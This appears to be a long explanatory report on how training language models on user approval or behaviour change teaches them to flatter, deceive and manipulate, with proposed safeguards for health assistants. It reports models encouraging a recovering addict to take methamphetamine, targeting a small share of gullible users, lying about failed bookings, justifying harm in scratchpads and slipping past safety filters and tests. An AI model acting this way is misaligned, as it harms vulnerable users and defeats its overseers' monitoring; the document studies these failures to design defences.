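Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether users' ratings could undo that safety training. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, chat with users simulated by another language model, which scored the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. They repeated the cycle with the updated model and more users until the ratings stopped rising.

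The researchers built four settings with about 128,000 opening situations in total. They call a user gameable if harmful means can lead that user to give positive feedback. At first, every simulated user was gameable.

| Setting | The user's situation | What raised the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, gambling or theft | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
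| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | Unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Taking the risk, which the simulation made enjoyable | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

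Before training, the model behaved acceptably almost everywhere. The main exceptions were some advice conversations and a strong tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model praised the plan as clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

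The safety training had made such replies rare, but the model could reach the worst of them gradually. A slightly more indulgent reply scored a little higher than a firm one, so the next version was slightly more indulgent on average, and its most indulgent replies went further than the previous version's.

### How the model harmed 2% of users

Realistically, not everyone with an addiction would reward encouragement, so the researchers also ran therapy talk with a mixed population, most of whom rated honest advice higher. The model could see notes about each person, as if from earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent people who could make their own decisions.

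When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful plans but behaved normally with everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening when the share was even smaller.

Simple arithmetic explains why rarity offers so little protection. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by G with gameable users and lowers it by L with the others, and a share p of users is gameable. If the model can't tell them apart, the harmful reply pays only when:

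p × G > (1 − p) × L

With p at 2%, sending everyone the harmful reply would raise the average reward only if G were more than 49 times as large as L. But if the model can tell from the notes who is gameable, it can send the harmful reply only to those users, gaining G and avoiding L. The shared policies in the health trials mostly sent people what worked on the average user. A language model is also a single policy for everyone, but each conversation gives it enough detail to treat people very differently.

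The model learned to target gameable users even when nothing described them as "gullible". In follow-up runs where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced the character notes with other cues. In one run the only difference was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to exploit the pattern even faster than before. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to find out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. The harmful replies to the others were mistakes under the training objective, since they lowered the model's ratings, but those users still received them.

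### Why standard tests missed it

The researchers gave the trained models two existing tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In one, the model answers quiz questions with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is…", to see whether the hint changes its accuracy. In the other, the model comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics after the user has given an opinion of it. The researchers also ran a toxicity test, in which a model completes unfinished sentences and a program checks the results for abusive language.

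Training on gameable users often left test scores unchanged, even when every user was gameable. When only 2% were, the therapy model's scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. The tests include no users who depend on the chatbot or ask for permission to relapse, so they don't prompt the harmful replies. A toxicity test would also miss these replies because it measures hostility and they are warm.

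The learned behaviour carried over to new situations: the model trained on advice conversations also lied when the researchers tested it on bookings. A more suitable test could therefore have detected the problem, but its designers would have had to guess which users and situations to include. Someone who has the training conversations can check those instead. Other language models recognised the blatant harm in the therapy and politics conversations, but often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice ones.

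### Reasoning that appealed to the user's own good

Williams and colleagues also gave a trained model a private scratchpad and told it to write out its goals and the reasons for them before replying. They compared two versions of one user that differed only in the character notes. The user, Pedro, was a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine and was afraid that exhaustion would make him lose his job.

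For the independent Pedro, the model planned to challenge his belief that he needed the drug, and suggested exercise or meditation. For the dependent Pedro, it reasoned that the drug would help him stay alert and feel worthy and hopeful. It also planned to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and then told him to take a small hit.

Almost all the harmful plans appealed to the user's wellbeing in this way. The researchers tried to rule out that justification by adding to the notes that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug. The model advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. In the other 19, it got around this warning, for example by asserting that the doctors were wrong.

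The model had not used a scratchpad during training, which rewarded only its replies. The researchers call the result "motivated reasoning", after the human habit of building arguments for what one already wants to do. The scratchpads are weak evidence of an intention to manipulate, because the instructions pushed the model hard to justify itself and, as the researchers caution, its written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply. They are better evidence about monitoring, since an auditor who skimmed the reasoning for hostile motives would mostly find concern for Pedro's job and self-respect.

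### Approval and behaviour change pull in opposite directions

The model earned its reward simply by pleasing the user, except in the advice setting. An adaptive health assistant usually earns its reward when the user does something. The two rewards may favour similar messages when the user is cooperative, but they favour different ones when the user is resistant. Suppose the woman tells her walking app that she isn't going out today, and the app could send one of three replies.

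| Reply | Chance of a thumbs up (invented) | Average extra steps (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| "You've earned a rest. Forget about it!" | 30% | 0 |
| "Is it the weather, your knee, or are you tired of the plan?" | 15% | 60 |
| "Your children are counting on you." | 5% | 90 |

Rewarding approval favours the first reply and makes the model more likely to agree with her, while rewarding steps favours the third and makes it more likely to press her. Neither reward favours the question, which is closest to what a good counsellor would ask.

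A message that annoys her lowers her rating, so the approval reward gives her some protection against nagging, which a step count does not. But it doesn't protect her against flattery, and if she really does want to walk more, a system that applauds every excuse is failing to help her.

The advice setting comes closest to rewarding behaviour change. After each reply, the simulation estimated how likely the user was to take the risk, then randomly determined whether they did. Users who took it had a good time and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model could therefore raise its later ratings by getting users to take the risk, and training greatly increased the share who did.

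Even so, those users were undecided, and the model was steering them toward something tempting, so it only had to leave out the drawbacks. Someone who has refused a walk five times needs a different kind of push, and the experiment doesn't show what the model would have learned to do with such a person.

In the booking setting, the model also steered users' behaviour to protect its ratings. After the booking tool failed, the model might ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If the user gave up on the trip, the failed booking no longer mattered. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the lies but led to more of this steering.

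Agreement can also be a way to pressure someone. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older language models answer posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In nearly every reply, the models expressed trust in the poster's judgement, often with the phrase in the title, before arguing against them. People whose arguments succeeded seldom did this. Crowdworkers thought the model's argument more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of comparisons, although they were guessing about someone else. Nobody had trained these models specifically to persuade. A model rewarded for steps might therefore learn to sympathise first and then make the user feel guilty, and its opening lines would look just like those of a model rewarded for approval.

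### Approval as a reward with real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the effects worse.

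OpenAI's automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user data. It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

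In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode confirms that ratings from real users can accompany the kind of shift Williams and colleagues had simulated a few months earlier. It can't show how much the ratings contributed, because the update combined several changes and the company called its explanation an early assessment.

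Meta ran a cleaner experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a larger Llama model partly to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to messages. About one message in a thousand gets one. They trained a second model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on the public, with at least a million user prompts for each.

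| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The farewells appeared because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The model learned to produce the ending, and with the high weight it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. By contrast, the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied pressured users to stay when they tried to leave, which is a distortion that a reward for time in the chat can produce.

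Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. When a user was having a bad day, for instance, a reply that offered encouragement and a list of resources scored higher than one that asked what was wrong. This change matters more for resistant users than the previous one, because an assistant that doesn't ask can't find out whether someone is ill, busy or no longer interested in the goal.

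Han and colleagues found the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They don't report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, so their experiment is evidence of a general drift toward pleasing people, but the targeting result remains untested on real users.

### Models trained to change minds or win customers

The closest evidence from real users on the other kind of reward comes from a study of political persuasion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss political issues with language models set up to persuade them. People rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

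In part of the study, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model that predicted how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method doesn't alter the chatbot's underlying model, but the reward is a change in the person's opinion, whether or not they enjoy the conversation.

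With open Llama models, the method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o. With the most advanced commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies were more alike, which left less to choose from.

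The selected replies contained more factual claims and didn't win through guilt or flattery. Across the whole study, the number of claims best predicted how persuasive a conversation would be. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so the errors may be a side effect of making so many claims. If the same holds for health, a system rewarded for change might press the woman with many statistics about heart disease, some of them wrong. This would look like rational persuasion to anyone who read the message log without checking the statistics.

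Personal information about the user helped much less, adding 0.4 points on average. It mattered more in the targeting experiment because the simulated therapy users wanted opposite things, so the right response depended on which user the model was talking to. Most people in the political study seem to have responded to much the same approach.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and selection would move people who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points, compared with 15.9 points for participants in general. The people who disagreed had further to move, though, and disagreeing with a policy is quite different from refusing to go for a walk. The study measured opinions, and someone can come to agree that walking is important but still not go.

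El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a reward closer to a commercial one. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the messages. The table shows how often another language model found a problem in the messages before and after this version of the training.

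| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

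Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a pitch for a watch case came to include "soft and flexible silicone", which was not in the product description. However, Llama's social media posts became more accurate, and most of the increases were small. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is for Qwen's social media posts, where the rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from different models or training methods, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was.

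El and Zou then showed real people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama. In 56% of 925 comparisons, people said the trained model's version would make them more likely to buy, though no one made an actual purchase. So training on simulated customers had taught the model something about real ones.

### The missing health experiment

No published study appears to have used real users' health behaviour to train an assistant that writes its own messages. Two studies come close in different ways.

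*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) seems to describe the same trial of exercise messages that Hofer and colleagues reported. The language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the messages, but the researchers did not train it on users' responses. The main outcomes were people's ratings of how motivating and useful the messages were, so the reward was closer to approval than to exercise. Participants rated messages about the costs of inactivity lower than messages about the benefits of exercise. A system trained on those ratings would tend to drop the warnings, while one trained on step counts would keep them if they got people to walk more.

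The other study shows how a language model responds to a refusal before any such training. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) told GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to act as a robot that persuades patients to attend physiotherapy. A scripted elderly patient refused four times, saying that she was not in the mood, then that she still wasn't up for it, then that her knee hurt, and finally that she seemed to have the flu. They generated 14 versions of the conversation, giving the model different information about itself, the patient and the treatment.

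After the first refusal, the model never offered an alternative to the session. After the second, it offered an alternative in four conversations and strongly recommended attending in another four. When the patient mentioned her knee, the model suggested in most replies that the therapist could adapt the session, and in three it strongly urged her to come. In one reply it claimed that physiotherapy could help with knee pain, though it had no information about what was wrong with the knee. In all 14 conversations, it stopped trying to persuade her once she mentioned the flu.

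Physiotherapists and carers had told the researchers in earlier work that a robot should make three attempts and then give up, and should not persuade anyone whom the session might harm. By that standard, the model sometimes gave up too soon and sometimes went on too long. When replies vary like this, training with a reward reinforces the ones that score best. If Vonschallen and colleagues had trained the model on attendance, and patients with sore knees came more often after insistent replies, training would have made those replies standard. Training on ratings might not have prevented this, since 27 people who judged some of the conversations in a second study found the robot more convincing when its instructions made it assertive and expressive.

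### Objections to the simulated experiments

Critics can reasonably say that Williams and colleagues built the result into their simulation. They chose settings where they expected trouble, and they told a language model to play users who reward bad advice. The booking tool always failed, and the risky choices in the advice setting always turned out well. The researchers admit that parts of this are unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. Their main defence is the targeting result, because it requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. They decided against training on real people because of the cost and the ethical problems. Instead, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

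That defence shows that this is possible, but simulated users are a poor guide to how likely it is. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compared simulated users with data from four behaviour-change studies. The language models predicted people's responses about as well as human guessers, and both did worse than predictions based on real behavioural data.

Real feedback is also much scarcer than in the simulation, where every reply got a score. Meta's users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. If 2% of users were gameable and reacted at that rate, a million messages would produce about 20 hearts from them, and only some of those would follow a harmful reply. A chatbot that sends a billion messages would get 20,000 hearts from these users, but an exercise app with a few hundred users would have almost nothing to learn from. A step counter would give the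 app far more feedback, because it records a result after every message without the user pressing anything.

Another objection is that the models were small and are now old. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model, and harmful behaviour increased in those too. They argue that imperfect feedback causes the harm, so a better training method would only exploit that feedback more effectively. Their results don't yet support this, because training on conversations of up to ten turns became unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns.

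Newer models may behave better to begin with. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading models in several simulated tasks and found that rates of manipulation varied widely with the task and the wording of the instructions. The most extreme rates appeared only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation, and telling a model that it had an incentive made no difference. But training on a reward changes the model itself, which telling it about an incentive does not. GPT-4o was one of the most widely used models in the world when an added reward based on users' ratings helped make it flatter users.

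## Which safeguards carry over to conversational assistants

HeartSteps is easy to limit because its algorithm can only send or withhold a prewritten suggestion. An assistant built on a language model can change its argument and tone with every reply, and the user can answer back. These differences weaken most of the safeguards from mobile health. The replacements in the last column are mostly proposals.

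| Safeguard | What it relies on | Does that hold in a conversation? | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | Reviewers can read every message first | No, the model writes new ones | Fixed wording for replies to a refusal, and tests on simulated users who refuse |
| Quiet times | The app starts every contact | Only for notifications | No unrequested suggestions in replies during quiet hours |
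| Availability rules | Sensors show when a message would be unsafe or badly timed | Partly, since someone who is typing can read but may not want advice | A refusal makes the user unavailable for that subject |
| Burden cost | Messages cost users about the same, and tired users respond less | No, one reply can hold several requests or a guilt trip | A cost for each request, plus users' own ratings of pushiness |
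| Shared policy | The policy has little information about each person | No, a conversation reveals a great deal | Tests that change only the user's details |
| Randomized comparison | The same few options recur | Only for types of message or whole versions of the assistant | Randomizing those, with silence as one option |
| Monitoring | Faults show up in counts | Partly, since counts reveal flooding but not pressure | Reviews of conversations, grouped by how users respond |
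| Consent | Researchers can describe the messages in advance | Partly, since they can describe the goal but not every argument | Separate consent to techniques, renewed when they change |
| Off switch | A refusal reaches the software that sends messages | Only if typing "stop" works like pressing the switch | Separate software that acts on typed refusals |

### What changes when the user can answer

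A quiet period after ten at night still works for notifications. But if the woman who ignored the walking suggestions opens the chat at eleven to ask why she sleeps badly, the assistant has to reply, and its reply could end with a suggestion about tomorrow's walk. A designer can let the assistant answer her question but forbid it to add a suggestion she didn't ask for. Availability rules have a similar gap, because she counts as available while she is typing, even though she may have opened the chat to complain about the last message.

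HeartSteps adds the same amount to its burden tally for every prompt. In a chat, a single reply might ask whether the user could walk for ten minutes, or five, or just to the corner, which is one message but three requests. Counting requests is better than counting messages, but it would still give a friendly question the same weight as a remark about the user's children, so the designers would also need to ask users how pushy the assistant feels.

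Sharing one policy across all users is the safeguard that weakens most in conversational assistants. Trella and colleagues gave the Oralytics algorithm only a few facts about each person and two options, so it could do little to single anyone out. A language model usually shares one policy across users too, but in simulations by Williams and colleagues it learned to exploit the 2% of users who rewarded harmful replies. They expect that training a separate version for each user would make this worse. Deleting the assistant's memory between conversations might help, because the model in those simulations recognized such users from background notes about them, although a user can also reveal a lot in a single conversation.

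Researchers also can no longer measure what one message does, because the assistant may never write it again. They can still randomly assign people to two versions of the assistant, or randomize the type of message. Either comparison could show that a version or message type gets people walking, but a good average could hide the few people the assistant pressures most.

An off switch carries over best, provided that people can find it. Google's health app includes an AI coach for subscribers, and users can turn off the coach's notifications at any time under "Push notifications" in the settings, according to Google's help pages. Users can also turn off the whole coach, but a reviewer at Android Authority found no way to remove its summaries and keep its other features. An August 2026 update lets users hide the coach from the app's opening view without turning it off, according to TechRadar's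 *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach*.

These controls are useful, and a company could offer them with any assistant. But someone annoyed mid-conversation will probably type "stop" before looking through a settings menu. If notifications can be changed only in that menu, the assistant may apologize, but the notifications will still arrive the next morning.

### Safety data and filters

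A company could instead try to prevent the model from learning manipulation during training. Williams and colleagues tested two ways to do this in the simulations where training on users' ratings had taught models to encourage drug use and lie about bookings.

The first safeguard was to mix safety examples into every round of training, using two public collections of human judgements about which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, probably because the two kinds of training hardly conflict. A model can refuse a stranger's dangerous request, as the safety examples train it to do, and still encourage a dependent user to relapse. The safety examples did improve the models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and abusive language, so a company relying on those tests would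 have thought the problem was shrinking.

The other method was a filter. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training, however much the user had liked them. Williams and colleagues tried four versions:

- a general question about whether the replies were harmful
- the same question with a set of written principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 removed
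- a general question again, but with the rejected conversations kept as examples of what to avoid

Filtering often reduced harm and worked better than adding safety data. No version was clearly best, though, and using the harm score together with the negative examples did not give the benefits of both.

In the booking conversations, with the filter in place, the assistant tried to talk users out of booking instead of lying about failed bookings. A false confirmation is easy to condemn, but a good travel agent might also ask whether someone wants to travel in bad weather. The assistant's question was manipulative because the booking had failed and the user couldn't see that.

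In the therapy and politics conversations, the judge did recognize and remove most of the harmful replies, but the trained model still produced such replies. It had learned from borderline conversations that the judge let through, and these slightly indulgent examples were enough to make it much more indulgent.

These results suggest that a filter that checks one message at a time would probably miss this kind of steering. The judge in the experiment missed it even with access to a whole conversation, although a short one of one or two exchanges. "Are you still planning to walk today?" is harmless on its own but becomes pressure after four refusals, and a filter can't distinguish the two cases from the sentence alone. It would also need information about how often the user has refused, what the assistant was trying to achieve, and what has happened out of the user's sight.

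A filter's accuracy can also fall as training goes on. Suppose a model writes 100 pressuring messages and the filter catches 95. Only the five it missed reach the training data. If those five earned high rewards, the next version of the model will write more messages of the kind the filter can't recognize. The catch rate before training therefore doesn't reliably predict the catch rate afterwards.

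Williams and colleagues filtered training data but did not test blocking replies before a user sees them. A company could do both. Blocking would stop the blatant replies that their model learned from borderline examples, but a judge that misses subtle steering in training data will also miss it in replies.

Changing who gives the feedback may help more. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the paid raters who judge its replies, so it can't learn a particular rater's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. The designers of a walking assistant could ask raters whether a conversation respected the user's refusal, and train the model on those judgements instead of on the user's steps.

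### A bandit picks the approach and a language model writes the message

The exercise study by Song and colleagues combined the old kind of system with the new. A contextual bandit chose one of four types of message: a prompt to review one's own activity, the benefits of exercise, the drawbacks of inactivity, or a comparison with other people. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a message of that type, using the person's answers to that day's survey and a short account of her day.

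People rated messages that the language model wrote for them higher than fixed templates. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 3.79 when the bandit chose the type of message and the model wrote it, and 2.76 when the bandit chose among templates. When the model also chose the type, the average was still 3.79, or 3.89 if it could see the past ten days. The templates were much shorter than the model's messages, so some of the gap may reflect length and detail.

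The combined design limits what the system can learn, because GPT-4 Turbo did not learn from ratings and the only part that did chose among four message types. The designers could read its estimate for each type and the probability of choosing it. If messages about the costs of inactivity began to displace the other types, an auditor would notice without reading any messages. The designers could also remove that type, or bar it once a user has refused.

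The bandit in this study was more limited still. As Song and colleagues write its formula, each type's score is a sum:

score = effect of the person's situation + effect of the message type

The first part is the same for all four types, so it can't change which one the bandit chooses. Self-doubt might lower the expected rating of every message, but it can't make the bandit choose warnings for people who doubt themselves. The bandit could learn to do that only if the formula included a term that combines the person's situation with the message type. Designers usually want such a term, since matching messages to people is the reason for using a contextual bandit. Leaving it out makes the system cruder but also prevents one kind of targeting.

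However, the language model still has freedom over the wording. A message about the "costs of inactivity" could be an accurate sentence about blood pressure or a prediction that her children will lose their mother. A comparison with other people can be true, invented or humiliating. Unlike the bandit, the language model also receives the diary entry in which she admits to feeling like a bad parent, so the part of the system with the most freedom has the most information about her weak points.

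The bandit's learning can also interact with the language model's writing. Suppose the reward is steps, and the language model happens to write harsher warnings for people who sound discouraged. If those people walk more, the bandit credits warnings as a category and sends them to everyone more often. The system then produces more harsh messages, even though nobody trained the language model to be harsh. A language model that is given a record of earlier messages and their ratings, as in one version in the study, can also pick up what works on a particular person after its training has finished.

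Song and colleagues acknowledge that free wording makes the set of possible actions effectively unlimited, which undermines the usual ways of measuring a bandit's performance. They describe two designs that address parts of this problem. In the first, by Brooks and colleagues, the algorithm treats each message as a random result of the bandit's choice and accounts for that uncertainty when it learns. In the second, by Karine and Marlin, a bandit proposes an action and a language model checks it against preferences the user has stated. The second design suits a resistant user better because it uses the language model to understand her objection rather than to overcome it.

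The exercise study also measured guilt, which few of these trials do. Among the 28 people who completed surveys before and after, guilt about not exercising fell by 0.68 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and agreement that exercise is a waste of time rose by 0.46. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions, and the final survey took place during an exam period. Participants had volunteered and filled in a survey each day before getting a message, so the results are weak evidence about someone who has stopped answering.

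### What the law and the model's maker require

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only above a threshold of harm. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether the technique is meant to distort the person's decision or only has that effect. A separate ban, with the same threshold, covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation.

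The simulated therapist that told a recovering addict to take methamphetamine would be a strong candidate for the ban. The message about the woman's children probably would not, because a half-hour walk rarely causes significant harm. Months of guilt might cause such harm, but somebody would have to show that they did. The Act's ban therefore covers only extreme cases, and most of the pressure that a health assistant might learn to use is not among them.

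A company's own rules can require more. In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values as the basis for the new version, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

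OpenAI distinguishes between what people ask for and what they might want on reflection. In a passage that the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, it warns against a model that chases immediate approval, but also against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may mention consequences that a user has overlooked and help her reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

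A walking assistant could therefore remind her once that in January she wanted to walk more, but it could not use that wish to override her refusal today. This is close to what counsellors are expected to do in motivational interviewing, and it rules out both flattering her and wearing her down.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those tests came before the 2026 revision, so they don't measure compliance with the new passage on agency. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

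The Spec also covers only OpenAI's models. A health company that trains an open model on its users' step counts doesn't have to follow it. Even with an OpenAI model, the company writes the instructions for its own app, within OpenAI's limits, and decides when the app sends notifications. Either way, the company needs its own rules for how the app responds when a user refuses.

### A user who says "stop asking"

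Suppose the assistant suggests a walk on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and the woman says no each time. On Friday she adds, "Stop asking." The company could handle this with a few rules, most of them in ordinary software that the language model can't change.

On Monday, the assistant accepts her answer and doesn't bring up walking again that day. If she mentions her knee, it can offer to adjust the plan. After Wednesday's refusal, it asks her once whether she still wants help with walking more, and makes it equally easy to change the plan, pause or stop. This question gives her a way out if it comes before she has said "stop asking", but after that it would be another attempt to persuade her.

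Friday's refusal is the third, so it would end the suggestions even if she had said nothing else. Physiotherapists and carers recommended the same limit of three attempts for a robot that persuades patients to attend sessions. The cap has to cover every attempt at the same goal, across notifications, chat and email. Only the user should be able to reset it, because a cap of three a day would allow 270 attempts in 90 days.

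When she types "stop asking", separate software records the refusal and sets the chance of a walking suggestion to zero, as HeartSteps does for someone who is driving. The refusal has no end date, unlike a snooze. The assistant gives a fixed reply saying that it has turned off walking suggestions and that she can turn them on again in the settings. The reply contains no question or expression of disappointment. If she asks about walking the next week, the assistant answers but does not resume the suggestions.

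The software will sometimes misunderstand the user, for example by taking "stop, you're making me laugh" for a refusal or by missing a polite refusal. It should lean towards stopping, because she can undo a mistaken stop with one tap, but if it misses a refusal, she learns that saying no has no effect.

The stop rule also makes filtering easier. Detecting whether a sentence suggests a walk is much easier than judging whether it manipulates someone, which is hard even for people. After a refusal, every such suggestion breaks the rule, however kind it sounds. A filter could still miss a remark about the lovely evening outside, so the system's reward should not encourage such remarks.

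Before the stop, a list of barred tactics limits how the assistant may respond to a "no". It would cover:

- guilt, including any mention of people who depend on her
- invented deadlines, statistics or comparisons with other users
- claims that the assistant feels hurt or needs her
- hints at something interesting if she stays in the conversation
- exaggerated agreement with her reasons, meant to make her argue the other side
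- sympathy that leads straight back to the same request

A list like this has the same weakness as the filters that Williams and colleagues tested, because a model optimized for results may learn a tactic that isn't on the list. It is most useful as a checklist for reviewers and a verifiable promise to users.

### A reward that cannot rise after a refusal

The reward needs the most care. If the user's steps still count toward it after she has refused, an insistent reply that gets her out of the door is scored as a success. After the first refusal, another attempt should therefore never earn a higher reward than staying silent. The question about her goal doesn't need a reward, because the software asks it by rule.

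Cutting the reward to zero when she says "stop" would give a system that plans ahead an incentive to prevent her from saying it. Suppose the system predicts that it will add 40 steps a day for the 60 days left in the programme, or 2,400 steps. If she says "stop", it loses credit for all of them. A reply that made her 10 percentage points less likely to say it would then save an expected 240 steps, as many as six days of successful suggestions add. The system could learn to change the subject when she sounds fed up, or to make stopping feel awkward. The booking model did something similar when it steered users away from discovering that a booking had failed.

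The designers can remove that incentive by giving the system a fixed credit when she refuses:

total reward = steps gained before the refusal + C

C is the number of steps the system could have expected to gain if she had continued, which is 2,400 here. Her refusal then leaves the expected total unchanged, and nothing the system does afterwards can raise it. The designers should estimate C from other users, so that the system can't increase it by pressing her harder beforehand. The estimate also has to be roughly right, because the system still gains by preventing refusals if C is too small, and gains by provoking them if C is too large. A bandit whose reward covers only the next half hour doesn't need the credit, because its reward never includes the later loss.

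### Comparing the messages that different users get

The last part is a regular audit that separately checks what the assistant writes to people who respond and to people who don't. An average over everyone can hide the problem. If 2% of users get pressuring messages half the time and the rest get them 1% of the time, about 2% of all messages are pressuring. A reviewer who read 200 messages at random would find about four. A reviewer who read 200 from each group would find about 100 in the first group and two in the second.

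However, the auditor should look separately at people who refuse and then give in. When the reward is for steps, pressure earns it only from these people, but splitting users into just two groups would count them as responders. The auditor should also look separately at unusually enthusiastic users, because when the reward is approval, the users most at risk are those who give the best ratings.

The reviewers should not know which group a message came from, and they need to see the conversation around it. The auditor can also run a paired test by keeping the request identical, changing only the notes about the person, and comparing the replies. Williams and colleagues did this with two versions of the same simulated user. Asking the assistant to explain itself is much less reliable. When Williams and colleagues asked their trained models to justify harmful replies, the models described the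 replies as harmless. When confronted about treating users differently, a model usually either refused to continue or said it had tailored its replies and kept defending them.

Large-scale audits of real conversations are feasible. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models to measure how often they undermined people's own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. Outsiders usually can't do this because the company holds the conversations. An outside auditor would need access to an anonymised sample.

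Very little of this package has evidence behind it as a safeguard for real users.

| Part | Tested or proposed? |
|---|---|
| Stop rule | Proposal for chat. The fitness programme stopped its emails after two failed reminders, but its trial did not test that rule. |
| Question about the goal | Proposal for an adaptive assistant. Counsellors ask similar questions as part of motivational interviewing, which researchers have tested. |
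| Cap of three attempts | Proposal, based on advice from physiotherapists and carers. |
| Barred tactics | Experiments have tested what several of the tactics do to people. The list itself is a proposal. |
| Fixed reward after refusal | Proposal. |
| Comparison of messages | Tested on simulated users, where paired notes exposed targeting. Proposal for real ones. |

### The people who might have changed their minds

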